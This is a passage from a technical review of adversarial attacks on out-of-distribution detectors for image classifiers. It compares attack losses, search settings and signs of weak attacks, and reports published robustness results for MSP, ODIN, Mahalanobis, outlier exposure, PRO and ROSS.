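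This is smallest when all ten probabilities are 0.1, which is also where MSP is lowest. For an outlier, the attack minimises the entropy of the output:

$$\ell_{\text{out}}(x') = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} F_i(x')\log F_i(x')$$

Entropy reaches zero when one class has all the probability, and MSP is then at its maximum of 1.

The substitutes agree with MSP at these end points but not everywhere in between. An output that gives two classes 50% each and the other eight about one in a million each has an MSP of 0.5 and an $\ell_{\text{in}}$ of 11.2. An output that gives one class 82% and the others 2% each has an MSP of 0.82 and an $\ell_{\text{in}}$ of 3.5. Minimizing $\ell_{\text{in}}$ therefore favors the second output, although an MSP detector is more likely to reject the first.

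It also matters how fast each quantity changes with the logits, because the attack computes its pixel gradients through them. The derivatives below follow from the softmax formula. Here $k$ is the top class, $H$ is the entropy, and $\mathbf{1}[j=k]$ is 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest.

| Quantity | Slope for logit $j$ | When one class has nearly 100% | When all classes have 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
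| MSP | $F_k(\mathbf{1}[j=k] - F_j)$ | near 0 | 0.09 for class $k$, −0.01 for the rest |
| Entropy | $-F_j(\log F_j + H)$ | near 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy to uniform | $F_j - 0.1$ | 0.9 for class $k$, −0.1 for the rest | 0 |
| Top logit minus mean logit | $\mathbf{1}[j=k] - 0.1$ | 0.9 for class $k$, −0.1 for the rest | 0.9 for class $k$, −0.1 for the rest |

For inliers, which usually start with a confident prediction, cross-entropy is a good choice because its slope stays large where MSP's slope almost disappears. One of the two flat regions of the entropy loss for outliers is at the uniform output, which outlier exposure trains a classifier to give for outliers. In practice this seems to be a small obstacle, since any departure from uniform restores a slope and the sign function discards its magnitude.

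The flat region at high confidence matters more for ODIN. With a temperature of 1000, ODIN's score depends almost entirely on the last quantity in the table, which can keep growing after the softmax has saturated. By then, the entropy loss provides little gradient for raising it further. The algorithm in the ALOE paper also uses the ordinary softmax output, without ODIN's temperature or its adjustment of the image. At a budget of 1/255, AUROC was 28.5% for ODIN and 10.3% for MSP, and some of that difference may come from a weaker attack on ODIN.

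In the ATOM paper, Chen and colleagues attack only outliers and use a different loss. Their attack *maximises* the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which avoids the flat region at high confidence. For the ATOM detector itself, whose classifier has an eleventh class for outliers, the attack lowers the probability of that class.

The Mahalanobis detector needs another loss. It combines the layer scores $M_\ell$ in a logistic regression, and in the ALOE paper the result is an estimated probability that the image is an inlier:

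$$p(x') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x') + b\right)}}$$

The attack maximises $-\log p(x')$ for inliers and $-\log(1-p(x'))$ for outliers. In both cases it makes the regression as wrong as possible.

Chen and colleagues state that this attack leaves out the detector's input preprocessing, a small ODIN-style adjustment that raises the score before the final reading. The attacker therefore computes gradients for a slightly different detector from the one under test. The difference isn't negligible at small budgets, because the size of the adjustment was chosen from values between 0 and 0.004, and 0.004 is about one grey level, the attacker's whole budget at 1/255. For an inlier, the preprocessing may undo part of the attack.

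The attack could fairly easily have included the adjustment, which adds $\eta \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x M_\ell(x))$ to the image. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so an attacker can treat the added term as a constant and take the gradient at the adjusted image. The published AUROC of 32.5% for Mahalanobis at 1/255 is already well below chance, and an end-to-end attack might have lowered it further.

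The signs in these formulas need checking before use. The ATOM paper gives $-\log p$ as the quantity to maximise for outliers, which would lower their scores if $p$ were again the probability of an inlier. Yet the attack reduced AUROC from 90.3% to 12.5%, so the regression must have used the opposite labels or the code must differ from the formula. A wrong sign is easy to spot because the detector does better under attack than without one.

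### Steps, step size, restarts and stopping

The published attacks differ a good deal in how hard they search. In the table, budgets and step sizes are in grey levels.

| Attack | Budget | Steps | Step size | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ALOE paper | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, ATOM paper | 8 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, earlier defences | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
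| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, their own defence | 8 | 100 | 0.2 | 1 |

The number of steps times the step size should be at least $2\varepsilon$, so that a pixel value starting at one end of its allowed range can reach the other. All four attacks meet this condition. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set the step size to $2.5\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so a longer attack covers the same total distance in smaller steps.

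A step as large as the budget makes the search coarse. If both are one grey level, then once a pixel value reaches the edge of its allowed range, its change from the original can only be −1, 0 or +1. This suits a nearly linear score, where the best change lies at the edges, better than a strongly curved one.

The algorithms in the ALOE paper return the perturbation from PGD's final step. With a fixed step size, this may not be the best one found, because a step can overshoot a peak. Keeping the best-scoring perturbation across all steps adds almost no computation. Restarts repeat the search from new random starting points, and each takes as much computation as the original attack. *RODEO* includes a PGD attack with 1,000 steps and 10 restarts, which takes 10,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for the attack in the ALOE paper. In the ATOM paper, Chen and colleagues say they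 use 40 steps by default to limit computation.

An evaluator could save time by stopping the attack as soon as the score crosses the threshold. This doesn't affect error rates at a fixed threshold, which depend only on which side of the threshold the score falls. But it distorts AUROC and a recalibrated FPR95, which depend on how far past the threshold the score could have gone. With the same two normal score distributions as before (means 3 and 0, standard deviation 1) and an attack that can raise each outlier's score by up to 1, the full attack gives a false positive rate of 36% and an AUROC of 92%. If the attack stops at the threshold, the false positive rate is still 36%, but the AUROC is about 97%, close to the 98% for clean images.

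### Attacking the classifier instead of the detector

Some defences are considered robust because they withstood an easier attack, which only tries to make the classifier give the wrong class. This attack maximises $-\log F_y(x')$, where $y$ is the correct class. Suppose the classifier starts with 98% for "truck", the correct class. As the attack proceeds, the output may pass through 50% truck and 50% frog, and end at 98% frog. MSP falls from 0.98 to 0.5 and then returns to 0.98, so the attack changes the predicted class but leaves the detection score where it started.

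Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared attacks on the classifier with attacks on the detection score, using OSAD (open-set adversarial defence). OSAD trains on attacked inliers, adds denoising layers and learns to reconstruct the clean image. Its designers had tested it with attacks on the classifier. Without an attack, its detection AUROC was 0.827. Attacking the classifier at 8/255 lowered this to 0.813, while attacking the detection score end to end lowered it to 0.544, a drop about twenty times as large. These results correspond to the setting in which only inliers are attacked.

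The same comparison on ATD, the defence that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose, gave 0.943 without an attack, 0.918 with an attack on the classifier and 0.837 with an attack on the detector. The gap between the two attacks is smaller here, but the attack on the detector again lowers the score more. An attack on the classifier also can't be used to measure the false positive rate, because it needs a correct label to attack and none of the ten labels is correct for an outlier.

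### Signs that an attack is too weak

A failed attack can make a detector look robust when it isn't, so evaluators need ways to tell the two cases apart. One common cause of false robustness is gradient masking, where the detector's gradients don't help the attack find small perturbations that would fool the detector, even though they exist.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More steps or restarts still raise the error rate | The search ends too soon | Increase both until the rate levels off |
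| A larger budget helps the defender | The search misses changes that the smaller budget already allowed | Start from the smaller budget's result; at a budget of 1, the false positive rate should reach 100% |
| Images made against another detector do more damage than direct attacks | Gradient masking | Compare the two; try a search that needs no gradients |
| Gradients are zero or nearly so | A saturated softmax, or an operation with no slope | Attack the logits, or substitute a smooth operation when computing gradients |
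| The same image gets a different score each time | The detector adds random noise | Average the gradient over many draws |

**More steps.** In the ATOM paper, Chen and colleagues raised the attack from 40 steps to 100 and added five restarts. The false positive rate of their own CIFAR-10 detector rose from 20.6% to 26.9%, and its AUROC fell from 88.9% to 83.8%. For ACET, a competing method that trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on attacked outliers, the false positive rate rose only from 74.5% to 76.7%. The ranking didn't change, but the 40-step test had understated ATOM's false positive rate by at least six points. Two measurements also can't show whether the rate had levelled off at 100 steps.

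Azizmalayeri and colleagues plotted AUROC after 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 attack steps for OSAD, ATD and HAT (helper-based adversarial training, a classifier defence). Ten steps were enough for OSAD and HAT, but ATD needed 50. These results support their decision to attack the earlier defences with 10 steps and their own, ATD, with 100, which would otherwise look like unequal treatment. They didn't plot every defence they tested, so it remains an assumption that ten steps are enough for the others.

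A level curve shows that one loss has run out of improvements from the chosen start. Another loss, or another kind of search, might still find more. AutoAttack addresses this by running four different attacks in sequence and keeping, for each image, the one that does the most damage. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used it on ATD at 8/255:

| Images attacked | AUROC, PGD with 100 steps | AUROC, AutoAttack |
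|---|---|---|
| Inliers | 0.837 | 0.834 |
| Outliers | 0.862 | 0.861 |
| Both | 0.693 | 0.688 |

AutoAttack was stronger than 100-step PGD in every row, but never by more than 0.005. For this detector, AutoAttack's larger set of attacks seems to add little to 100-step PGD.

**Larger budgets.** Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the best attack can't do less damage at the larger budget. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the inliers for a vision transformer scored with OpenMax, the AUROC was 0.339 at 4/255 and 0.346 at 8/255. On the same images, the strongest attack at 8/255 would give an AUROC no higher than 0.339. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion about a detector this fragile, but it shows that the ten-step attack failed to find the most damaging perturbations at 8/255.

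The ALOE paper has a larger reversal with a less certain cause. The AUROC of the ALOE detector on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.5% at 3/255 to 75.5% at 4/255. Chen and colleagues seem to have trained a new network for each budget, since the number of attack steps used in training depends on the budget. They ran each experiment only once, so the network at 4/255 may have happened to be more robust. If both results came from the same network, the attack would have to be at fault.

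If a detector's gradients are uninformative, an attacker can perturb images against a different detector and try them on this one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues made such images against seven other detectors and gave them to ATD. With both inliers and outliers perturbed, ATD's AUROC was between 0.865 and 0.928, compared with 0.693 under direct attack. The direct attack was therefore stronger, as one would expect if ATD's gradients are informative.

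The most damaging transfers came from HAT, which is unsurprising because ATD uses HAT's network to extract features. The test was somewhat lenient, since the attack on the other detectors took a single step. Earlier work had found that single-step perturbations transfer better, but no one knows whether that holds for detection scores. Still, a multi-step transfer attack would have to lower AUROC by another 0.17 to match the direct attack.

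**Saturated softmax.** When the top logit exceeds the other nine by about 20, their combined probability is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1. The computed gradient of MSP is then 0 for the top logit and only about two billionths in size for each of the others. PGD uses the sign of each pixel's gradient, so small gradients alone don't stop it, but the top logit no longer contributes to those gradients. Attacking the logits directly preserves its contribution.

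Rounding can also distort the result after a successful attack, because AUROC counts a pair of images with equal scores as half correct. The ATOM paper reports an extreme case with ROWL, a detector that outputs only 0 or 1. ROWL accepts 98.96% of clean inliers, and under attack it also accepts nearly every outlier, with a false positive rate of 99.98%. Nearly all pairs of accepted inliers and outliers are ties, so AUROC should be about 98.96% ÷ 2 = 49.48%. The reported figure is 49.49%, which looks like chance even though the attack almost always succeeds.

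The same effect probably explains an odd result for MSP. Under the 8/255 attack on outliers, its AUROC was between 13.7% and 14.1% on all six outlier sets. ODIN never got above 0.6%, although it used the same kind of ordinarily trained network and was attacked with the same loss. If the attacked outliers all have a top probability that rounds to 1, an AUROC of 13.7% means that about 27% of the clean inliers do too. MSP's higher AUROC would then be due to rounding rather than resistance to the attack. Ranking the images by the gap between their logits would break the ties.

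**Randomness.** Some detectors add noise to the image before scoring it, so the gradient differs on every run and a single draw may point the wrong way. The attack should follow the average over $n$ draws of the noise $z$:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x S(x+\delta+z_i)$$

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, compute their score from 25 noisy copies, while their main PGD test follows the gradient of the underlying score. The evaluator should score the final adversarial image again with fresh noise, because keeping the best of many noisy scores would count lucky draws as successes and could make the measured error too high.

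### Adaptive attacks from 2025 and 2026

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. An attack on an outlier often only needs to optimise the complete detection score. An attacker who wants an inlier to be both misclassified and accepted has two goals that can conflict, and much recent work is about how to pursue them together.

The usual approach is to add the two goals with a weight λ, as in the *TriScore* experiments. A poorly chosen λ can understate the danger and also rank networks in the wrong order. Researchers usually apply the four kinds of network tested in *TriScore* to larger images than CIFAR-10's. Under an attack on the classifier alone, the rate of undetected mistakes was 77.0% for ResNet-50, 44.7% for RegNet, 33.2% for ViT-B/16 and 16.3% for Swin-T, so Swin-T looked safest. With the best of the tested weights, the rates were 96.0%, 97.2%, 86.5% and 99.3%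 respectively, and Swin-T was the worst of the four.

The images made against TriScore were not optimised against five simpler scores, including MSP and energy, but still got past them at least 99% of the time at the threshold that rejects 5% of inliers. *TriScore* therefore does not claim robustness to attackers who know the detector.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a detector that compares the classifier's predictions on an image and on several transformed copies. An ordinary attack may change the prediction on the original but not on the copies, so the detector flags the image. The adaptive attack therefore includes every transformation in its loss, which rewards a wrong prediction on the original and penalises any copy whose predicted class or confidence differs from the original's. It takes 20 steps of $\varepsilon/8$ at budgets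 of 4/255 and 8/255, while the paper's ordinary attack takes 10 steps of $\varepsilon/4$. Both can move a total of $2.5\varepsilon$, so the adaptive attack differs in its loss and its smaller steps.

Research on the related problem of detecting attacked inliers offers two further tools. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses both on CIFAR-10 against a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Orthogonal-PGD avoids having to choose λ by removing from the gradient for one goal the part that would work against the other. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles operations that have no useful gradient by running the real operation to compute the score and substituting a smooth one to compute the gradient. Treating the Mahalanobis detector's adjustment as a constant is a simple case of the same idea.

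## Error rates of ordinarily trained detectors, with and without smoothing

Most detectors use the output of a classifier trained only on unaltered images. Any defence has to improve on these detectors' error rates under attack.

### Five scores on a ResNet-18

Stoica and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ran 40 steps of PGD along the gradient of the score under test, with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and averaged the results over three training runs and the six outlier sets of the OpenOOD benchmark.

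Three of the five scores are MSP, energy and ODIN. GEN (generalised entropy) measures how far the probability is spread out among the classes:

$$S_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} F_{(j)}(x)^a\,\big(1-F_{(j)}(x)\big)^a$$

Here $F_{(1)}, \dots, F_{(M)}$ are the $M$ largest probabilities. With an exponent $a$ below 1, even a small probability outside the top class lowers the score noticeably. The fifth score, fDBD (fast decision boundary based detector), estimates how far the image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. Outliers tend to lie closer to these boundaries.

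The benchmark has one attack that lowers scores, PGD-min, and one that raises them, PGD-max. Stoica and colleagues state in their supplement that PGD-min perturbs the inliers and PGD-max the outliers, so each attack is one-sided.

FPR95 rose to nearly 100% under PGD-min, which leaves the outliers clean. With a fixed threshold, FPR95 would have stayed at its pre-attack value, so the threshold must have been recalibrated on the attacked inliers.

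The benchmark's robustness results have no column for clean inputs. For four of the scores, *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a close substitute, with tests of OpenOOD's default ResNet-18 on the same six outlier sets. Each cell below gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent.

| Score | Clean | Inliers attacked, 2/255 | Inliers attacked, 4/255 | Inliers attacked, 8/255 | Outliers attacked, 2/255 | Outliers attacked, 4/255 | Outliers attacked, 8/255 |
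|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.21 / 89.83 | 74.24 / 68.44 | 92.40 / 48.73 | 99.53 / 27.89 | 92.59 / 57.81 | 99.27 / 25.06 | 99.99 / 3.76 |
| Energy | 48.24 / 90.00 | 83.21 / 72.34 | 95.94 / 51.22 | 99.82 / 20.79 | 93.80 / 55.20 | 99.34 / 22.85 | 99.99 / 3.24 |
| GEN | 41.04 / 90.30 | 77.84 / 72.01 | 93.97 / 52.36 | 99.70 / 26.04 | 93.09 / 56.93 | 99.31 / 24.07 | 99.99 / 3.51 |
| ODIN | 63.81 / 86.26 | 89.03 / 69.08 | 97.56 / 50.43 | 99.92 / 24.81 | 93.22 / 52.57 | 98.84 / 25.85 | 99.98 / 5.62 |
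| fDBD | – | 59.92 / 76.23 | 82.87 / 58.89 | 97.25 / 35.54 | 78.99 / 69.51 | 96.00 / 43.52 | 99.64 / 17.86 |

A detector that scored images at random would have an FPR95 of 95% and an AUROC of 50%. When the attacker perturbs the outliers, all five scores do worse than random once the perturbation reaches 4/255. At 8/255, MSP accepts 99.99% of the perturbed outliers and scores a random perturbed outlier above a random clean inlier about 96% of the time. fDBD is the most robust of the five, with an AUROC of 17.86% at 8/255, about 12 points above the next best, though its FPR95 is nearly as bad as the others'.

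Attacks on outliers do more damage than attacks on inliers in every pair of cells. A likely reason is that an attacker needs to make only one of the ten classes look convincing to get an outlier accepted, but has to hold down all ten to get an inlier rejected. Weak gradients may also contribute, since MSP is almost flat when a confident inlier saturates the softmax. They can't be the whole explanation, because energy shows the same gap even though its slopes with respect to the logits are the ten class probabilities, which add up to 1 and so can't all be small.

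ODIN should have a small advantage against attacks on outliers. It perturbs every image slightly to raise its score before scoring it. This raises the scores of clean inliers, but has little effect on an outlier that the attacker has already pushed near a local maximum. Stoica and colleagues claim this advantage, and their table is consistent with it, giving ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-100 at 4/255 as 27.76% under PGD-min and 31.36% under PGD-max. Their text gives the two figures the other way round, which would contradict the claim. On CIFAR-10, the effect is too small to matter. With outliers attacked, ODIN's AUROC is 5 points below MSP's at 2/255 and 2 points above it at 8/255, where both detectors accept practically everything.

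### Earlier results at one grey level

Chen and colleagues found a similar collapse in the 2020 ALOE paper with a much smaller perturbation budget. They tested a DenseNet on six sets of far outliers and attacked the in-distribution images and the outliers at once.

| Detector | FPR95, clean | FPR95, 1/255 | AUROC, clean | AUROC, 1/255 | AUROC, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.67% | 99.98% | 91.61% | 10.34% | 1.16% |
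| ODIN | 25.76% | 93.45% | 93.92% | 28.45% | 5.67% |
| Mahalanobis | 31.01% | 89.75% | 88.53% | 32.54% | 5.90% |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | 4.47% | 99.99% | 98.54% | 25.13% | 5.99% |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 4.17% | 99.02% | 98.55% | 34.29% | 8.89% |

The most striking case is outlier exposure, which cut the clean FPR95 from 52% to under 5%, but a perturbation of one grey level (1/255) eliminated the entire gain. ODIN and Mahalanobis appear slightly more robust at 1/255, though the attacks on them were incomplete, and most of their advantage disappears at 2/255.

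At the same budget of 2/255, MSP's AUROC is 1% in this older test and between 58% and 68% in the 2026 benchmark. The older test perturbs both the in-distribution images and the outliers, and it uses a different network and different outlier sets, so the gap isn't evidence that newer networks are more robust.

The damage from a perturbation of one grey level (1/255) also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues ran the same test with 43 kinds of German traffic sign as inliers. Outlier exposure separated these from the outliers almost perfectly on clean images, with an FPR95 of 0.02%. At 1/255 it still had an FPR95 of 25.85% and an AUROC of 96.09%, but the wider margin did not protect it at 4/255, where the FPR95 was 99.97%.

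### Large pretrained networks

All of these networks are small. Larger networks are much better at telling similar images apart, and *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested whether they also withstand attacks better. The paper used a large vision transformer pretrained on millions of images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. It treated CIFAR-100 images as inliers and CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the reverse of the usual arrangement. On clean images, the Mahalanobis score on this network reached an AUROC of 97.98%, compared with about 96% for people doing the same task.

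Fort also tested a variant, the relative Mahalanobis score. It subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the inliers together, so that what remains is how much better the image fits a particular class:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c\big(D_c(x) - D_0(x)\big)$$

$D_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $D_0$ is the distance to the single Gaussian. He perturbed only the outliers, 128 of them in the main test, at a budget of 1/255.

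| Score | Resolution at which the attacker works | AUROC, clean | AUROC, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 384 × 384 | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 384 × 384 | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 384 × 384 | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| Mahalanobis | 32 × 32 | 97.98% | 93.11% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 32 × 32 | 97.11% | 90.13% |

The resolution of the attacked image affects the result more than the choice of score. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so the system enlarges each CIFAR picture before scoring it. In the main test, Fort's attack altered the enlarged image, which has 442,368 values, compared with 3,072 in the original. When the attack altered the original instead, it lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by only 5 points.

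Changing one value in the small picture moves a patch of about 144 values in the enlarged image together, and the effects partly cancel where the slopes of those values have opposite signs. An attacker who works on the enlarged image can move each of the 144 values in whichever direction helps the attack most. The 384 × 384 rows therefore describe a system that accepts large images from outside, and comparing them with ordinary CIFAR-10 results at 1/255 overstates how fragile the transformer is.

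The 32 × 32 rows probably err the other way, understating the damage an attack can do. Fort's attack takes steps of 0.0003 and records the score once the largest change to any pixel value reaches 1/255, after about 13 steps. Values whose gradient changed sign along the way have by then changed by less than 1/255, so a PGD attack that kept going could do more damage. Fort also plotted the comparison between resolutions from only 32 attacked images. It is reasonable to conclude that a large pretrained network can resist a change of one grey level in a small image much better than a DenseNet does, at least when only the outliers are attacked, but these results are little evidence of how it would perform at 8/255.

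Two remedies that Fort recommends look good at high resolution. One is the relative Mahalanobis score, but its advantage is gone at 32 × 32, where it loses 7 points and the standard version loses 5. The other is averaging the scores of two networks. With images of 224 × 224 pixels and the standard Mahalanobis score, the pair had an AUROC of 68.67% under attack, compared with 56.14% and 54.94% for its members. With the relative score, the pair reached 78.64%. (Fort's table prints the drop for that last case as 9.05 points, but the AUROCs beside it differ by 19.05.)

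Training on images and text together didn't help. A CLIP-based detector, which compares the picture with the names of inlier and outlier classes, fell from an AUROC of 94.68% to below 10%. When house numbers, which are far outliers, replaced CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC started higher, at 99.40%, and ended lower, at 34.47%. Fort calls this weak evidence that far outliers are easier to disguise.

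### Why good clean results give no protection

Clean images show how a score behaves at particular points, while an attack depends on how steeply it changes around them. These can differ greatly, because an image has so many values. Suppose that an outlier's top logit leads the other nine by 1, which gives an MSP of 23%, and that this lead has an average slope of 0.1 with respect to each of the 3,072 values. If the response is roughly linear, the best change at 8/255 raises the lead by

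$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.1 \approx 9.6$$

and MSP becomes 99.98%. Now let every value change by the same eight levels, but up or down at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the lead typically moves by only about $\tfrac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \times 0.1 \approx 0.17$, which changes MSP by about 3 percentage points. The attacker's change is 55 times as effective as a random one of the same size.

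A network can therefore do well on clean and even noisy images while remaining extremely sensitive in one direction that ordinary test images almost never take. The same is true of classification accuracy in the ALOE paper, where the ordinarily trained classifier labelled 94.08% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 25.38% after an attack on the classifier at 1/255.

The same reasoning explains the collapse of outlier exposure. Its training loss rewards a uniform output on the auxiliary outliers but does not constrain the output on nearby images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, reported the same problem with a related method. Classifiers they trained to give low-confidence predictions on noise images still gave high-confidence predictions close to those images. They therefore trained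 on attacked noise images instead, a method called ACET.

Their main theorem concerns a different weakness, which is that nothing in these networks makes confidence fall as an image becomes less familiar. A ReLU network is built from linear operations and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are exactly linear, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The argument takes three steps:

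1. Pick almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. From some point on, $\alpha x$ stays in a single region.
2. In that region, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. Unless two rows are identical, the lead of the top class grows without limit.
3. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into certainty, so $\max_i F_i(\alpha x) \to 1$ as $\alpha \to \infty$.

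When the logits are divided by a fixed temperature, as in ODIN, the same thing happens at a larger $\alpha$. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, instead give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't grow beyond 1. It is also of little use for small budgets, since an attack at 8/255 stays very close to the starting image. It does show that an ordinary network doesn't become unsure by default on unfamiliar inputs. The score changes steeply with the input, which explains why an attacker needs only a small perturbation to get a confident prediction on an outlier.

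### PRO: reading the lowest nearby score

Some defences leave the network as it is and change only how the detector reads it. PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection), the method of Chen, Yeh and colleagues, runs a short attack of its own on every image it receives. From $x_0 = x$, it takes $K$ steps that lower the score and then keeps the lowest value it has seen:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x_{t-1})\big), \qquad S_{\text{PRO}}(x) = \min_{0\le t\le K} S(x_t)$$

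This is ODIN's adjustment with the sign reversed and several steps instead of one. It works if outliers' scores fall further than inliers' scores, and Chen, Yeh and colleagues observed that they do. They attribute the difference to training, which rewards confident predictions on inliers but not on outliers. Keeping the minimum score is necessary because a large step can overshoot and raise many outliers' scores, even though its direction initially lowers them.

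They also give a bound that links PRO to robust classifiers. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be an upper limit on the classifier's average loss on inliers when an attacker makes that loss as large as possible within the budget. For every inlier, MSP is at least the probability of the correct class, so the average of the lowest $\log S_{\text{MSP}}$ is above $-\mathcal{E}$. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), and it follows that

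$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{inliers}}\Big[\min_{\delta} S_{\text{MSP}}(x+\delta)\Big] > e^{-\mathcal{E}}$$

For example, a worst-case loss of 0.5 keeps the average lowest MSP above 60%. The bound applies only to inliers, so it doesn't limit how high an attacker can push an outlier's MSP.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, PRO reduced the average FPR95 of MSP from 37.21% to 31.38% and that of GEN from 41.04% to 29.60%. The largest gains were on near outliers such as CIFAR-100, where GEN's FPR95 fell from 58.75% to 37.38%. MSP's AUROC barely changed, and its FPR95 on MNIST rose from 23.64% to 28.73%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in the network's feature space did slightly better on average, with an FPR95 of 27.52%.

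Chen, Yeh and colleagues got a much lower FPR95, 19.82%, by using PRO with GEN on another network. They call that network adversarially trained, but they chose it for its accuracy on common image corruptions, so the result doesn't show how PRO would perform on a network trained against PGD. PRO also helps less as the number of classes grows, because inliers' scores become less stable too. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, it improved detection mainly for near outliers.

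### Median smoothing and ROSS

Median smoothing uses random noise, whereas PRO uses gradients. The detector scores many noisy copies of the image and takes the median. An attacker chooses a perturbation based on the gradients at one exact point. The gradients differ at the noisy copies, so the perturbation should lose some of its effect there, and a few extreme scores have little effect on the median.

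ROSS (robust OOD detector via synergistic smoothing), the method that Stoica and colleagues propose, adds a reward for stability. It proceeds as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the image, 25 times over, and score each copy with a base score such as GEN.
2. Take the median of the 25 scores, $S_{\text{med}}$.
3. Take the median distance of the 25 scores from $S_{\text{med}}$. This is the median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, and it is small if the score is stable.
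4. Combine the two, with $\lambda = 0.05$:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

$S_{95}$ is the median score that 95% of held-out inliers exceed. If an image's median score $S_{\text{med}}$ is below $S_{95}$, the formula reduces to $S_{\text{ROSS}} = S_{\text{med}}$. Otherwise, it becomes $S_{\text{ROSS}} = S_{\text{med}} + \lambda(S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})/\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which adds more to the score of a stable image because its $\sigma_{\text{med}}$ is smaller.

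For example, take MSP as the base score and let $S_{95}$ be 0.80. An image with a median of 0.90 and a deviation of 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.5 and scores 1.40. If its deviation were 0.05, the bonus would be 0.1 and the score 1.00. An image with a median of 0.75 is below $S_{95}$, so it gets no bonus and scores 0.75 however stable it is. The bonus has this cut-off because some far outliers have low but very stable scores, and rewarding stability alone would raise their scores.

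Under this formula, the bonus never moves an image's score across $S_{95}$. A detector with its threshold at $S_{95}$, which accepts about 95% of inliers, therefore accepts the same images under ROSS as under plain median smoothing. The same is true for any lower threshold.

Yet the reported figures differ. With GEN on clean CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 was 53.79% for the median alone and 45.77% for ROSS, and raising $\lambda$ from 0.005 to 0.1 reduced it from 51.68% to 45.02%. Under the formula, this can happen only if the test threshold was above $S_{95}$. The held-out and test inliers may have had slightly different fifth percentiles, or the code may not match the formula. With fDBD as the base score, ROSS had no advantage on clean images (40.31%, against 40.11% for the median).

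A naive alternative, dividing the median by the deviation, averaged an AUROC of only 39.02% with GEN. This is probably because GEN scores are never positive, so dividing by a small deviation lowers a stable image's score. With MSP, which is always positive, the ratio had the same FPR95 as ROSS, 43.98%.

Smoothing with ROSS lowers AUROC on clean images, from 90.30% to 84.72% for GEN and by about as much for MSP and energy. It adds little time because a graphics card can process the 25 copies together. On a consumer card, scoring an image with MSP took 9.6 milliseconds without ROSS and 11.4 with it.

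### PRO and ROSS under attack

Stoica and colleagues put both methods through the same 40-step attacks. The cells again give FPR95, then AUROC, in percent.

| Detector | Inliers attacked, 2/255 | Inliers attacked, 4/255 | Inliers attacked, 8/255 | Outliers attacked, 2/255 | Outliers attacked, 4/255 | Outliers attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO with GEN | 58.60 / 81.80 | 78.11 / 71.85 | 94.08 / 55.99 | 79.16 / 73.01 | 96.73 / 41.28 | 99.82 / 10.54 |
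| PRO with fDBD | 54.07 / 82.65 | 73.79 / 72.38 | 92.13 / 54.11 | 61.83 / 74.88 | 93.38 / 47.59 | 99.50 / 19.62 |
| ROSS with MSP | 56.09 / 77.65 | 68.32 / 69.71 | 85.99 / 52.29 | 55.87 / 77.65 | 69.03 / 69.98 | 89.83 / 52.65 |
| ROSS with energy | 63.18 / 78.01 | 75.06 / 71.48 | 90.74 / 56.99 | 59.94 / 80.57 | 79.87 / 69.96 | 93.67 / 51.17 |
| ROSS with GEN | 58.42 / 78.75 | 70.83 / 71.95 | 88.30 / 56.85 | 58.80 / 78.78 | 70.35 / 71.62 | 88.08 / 54.32 |
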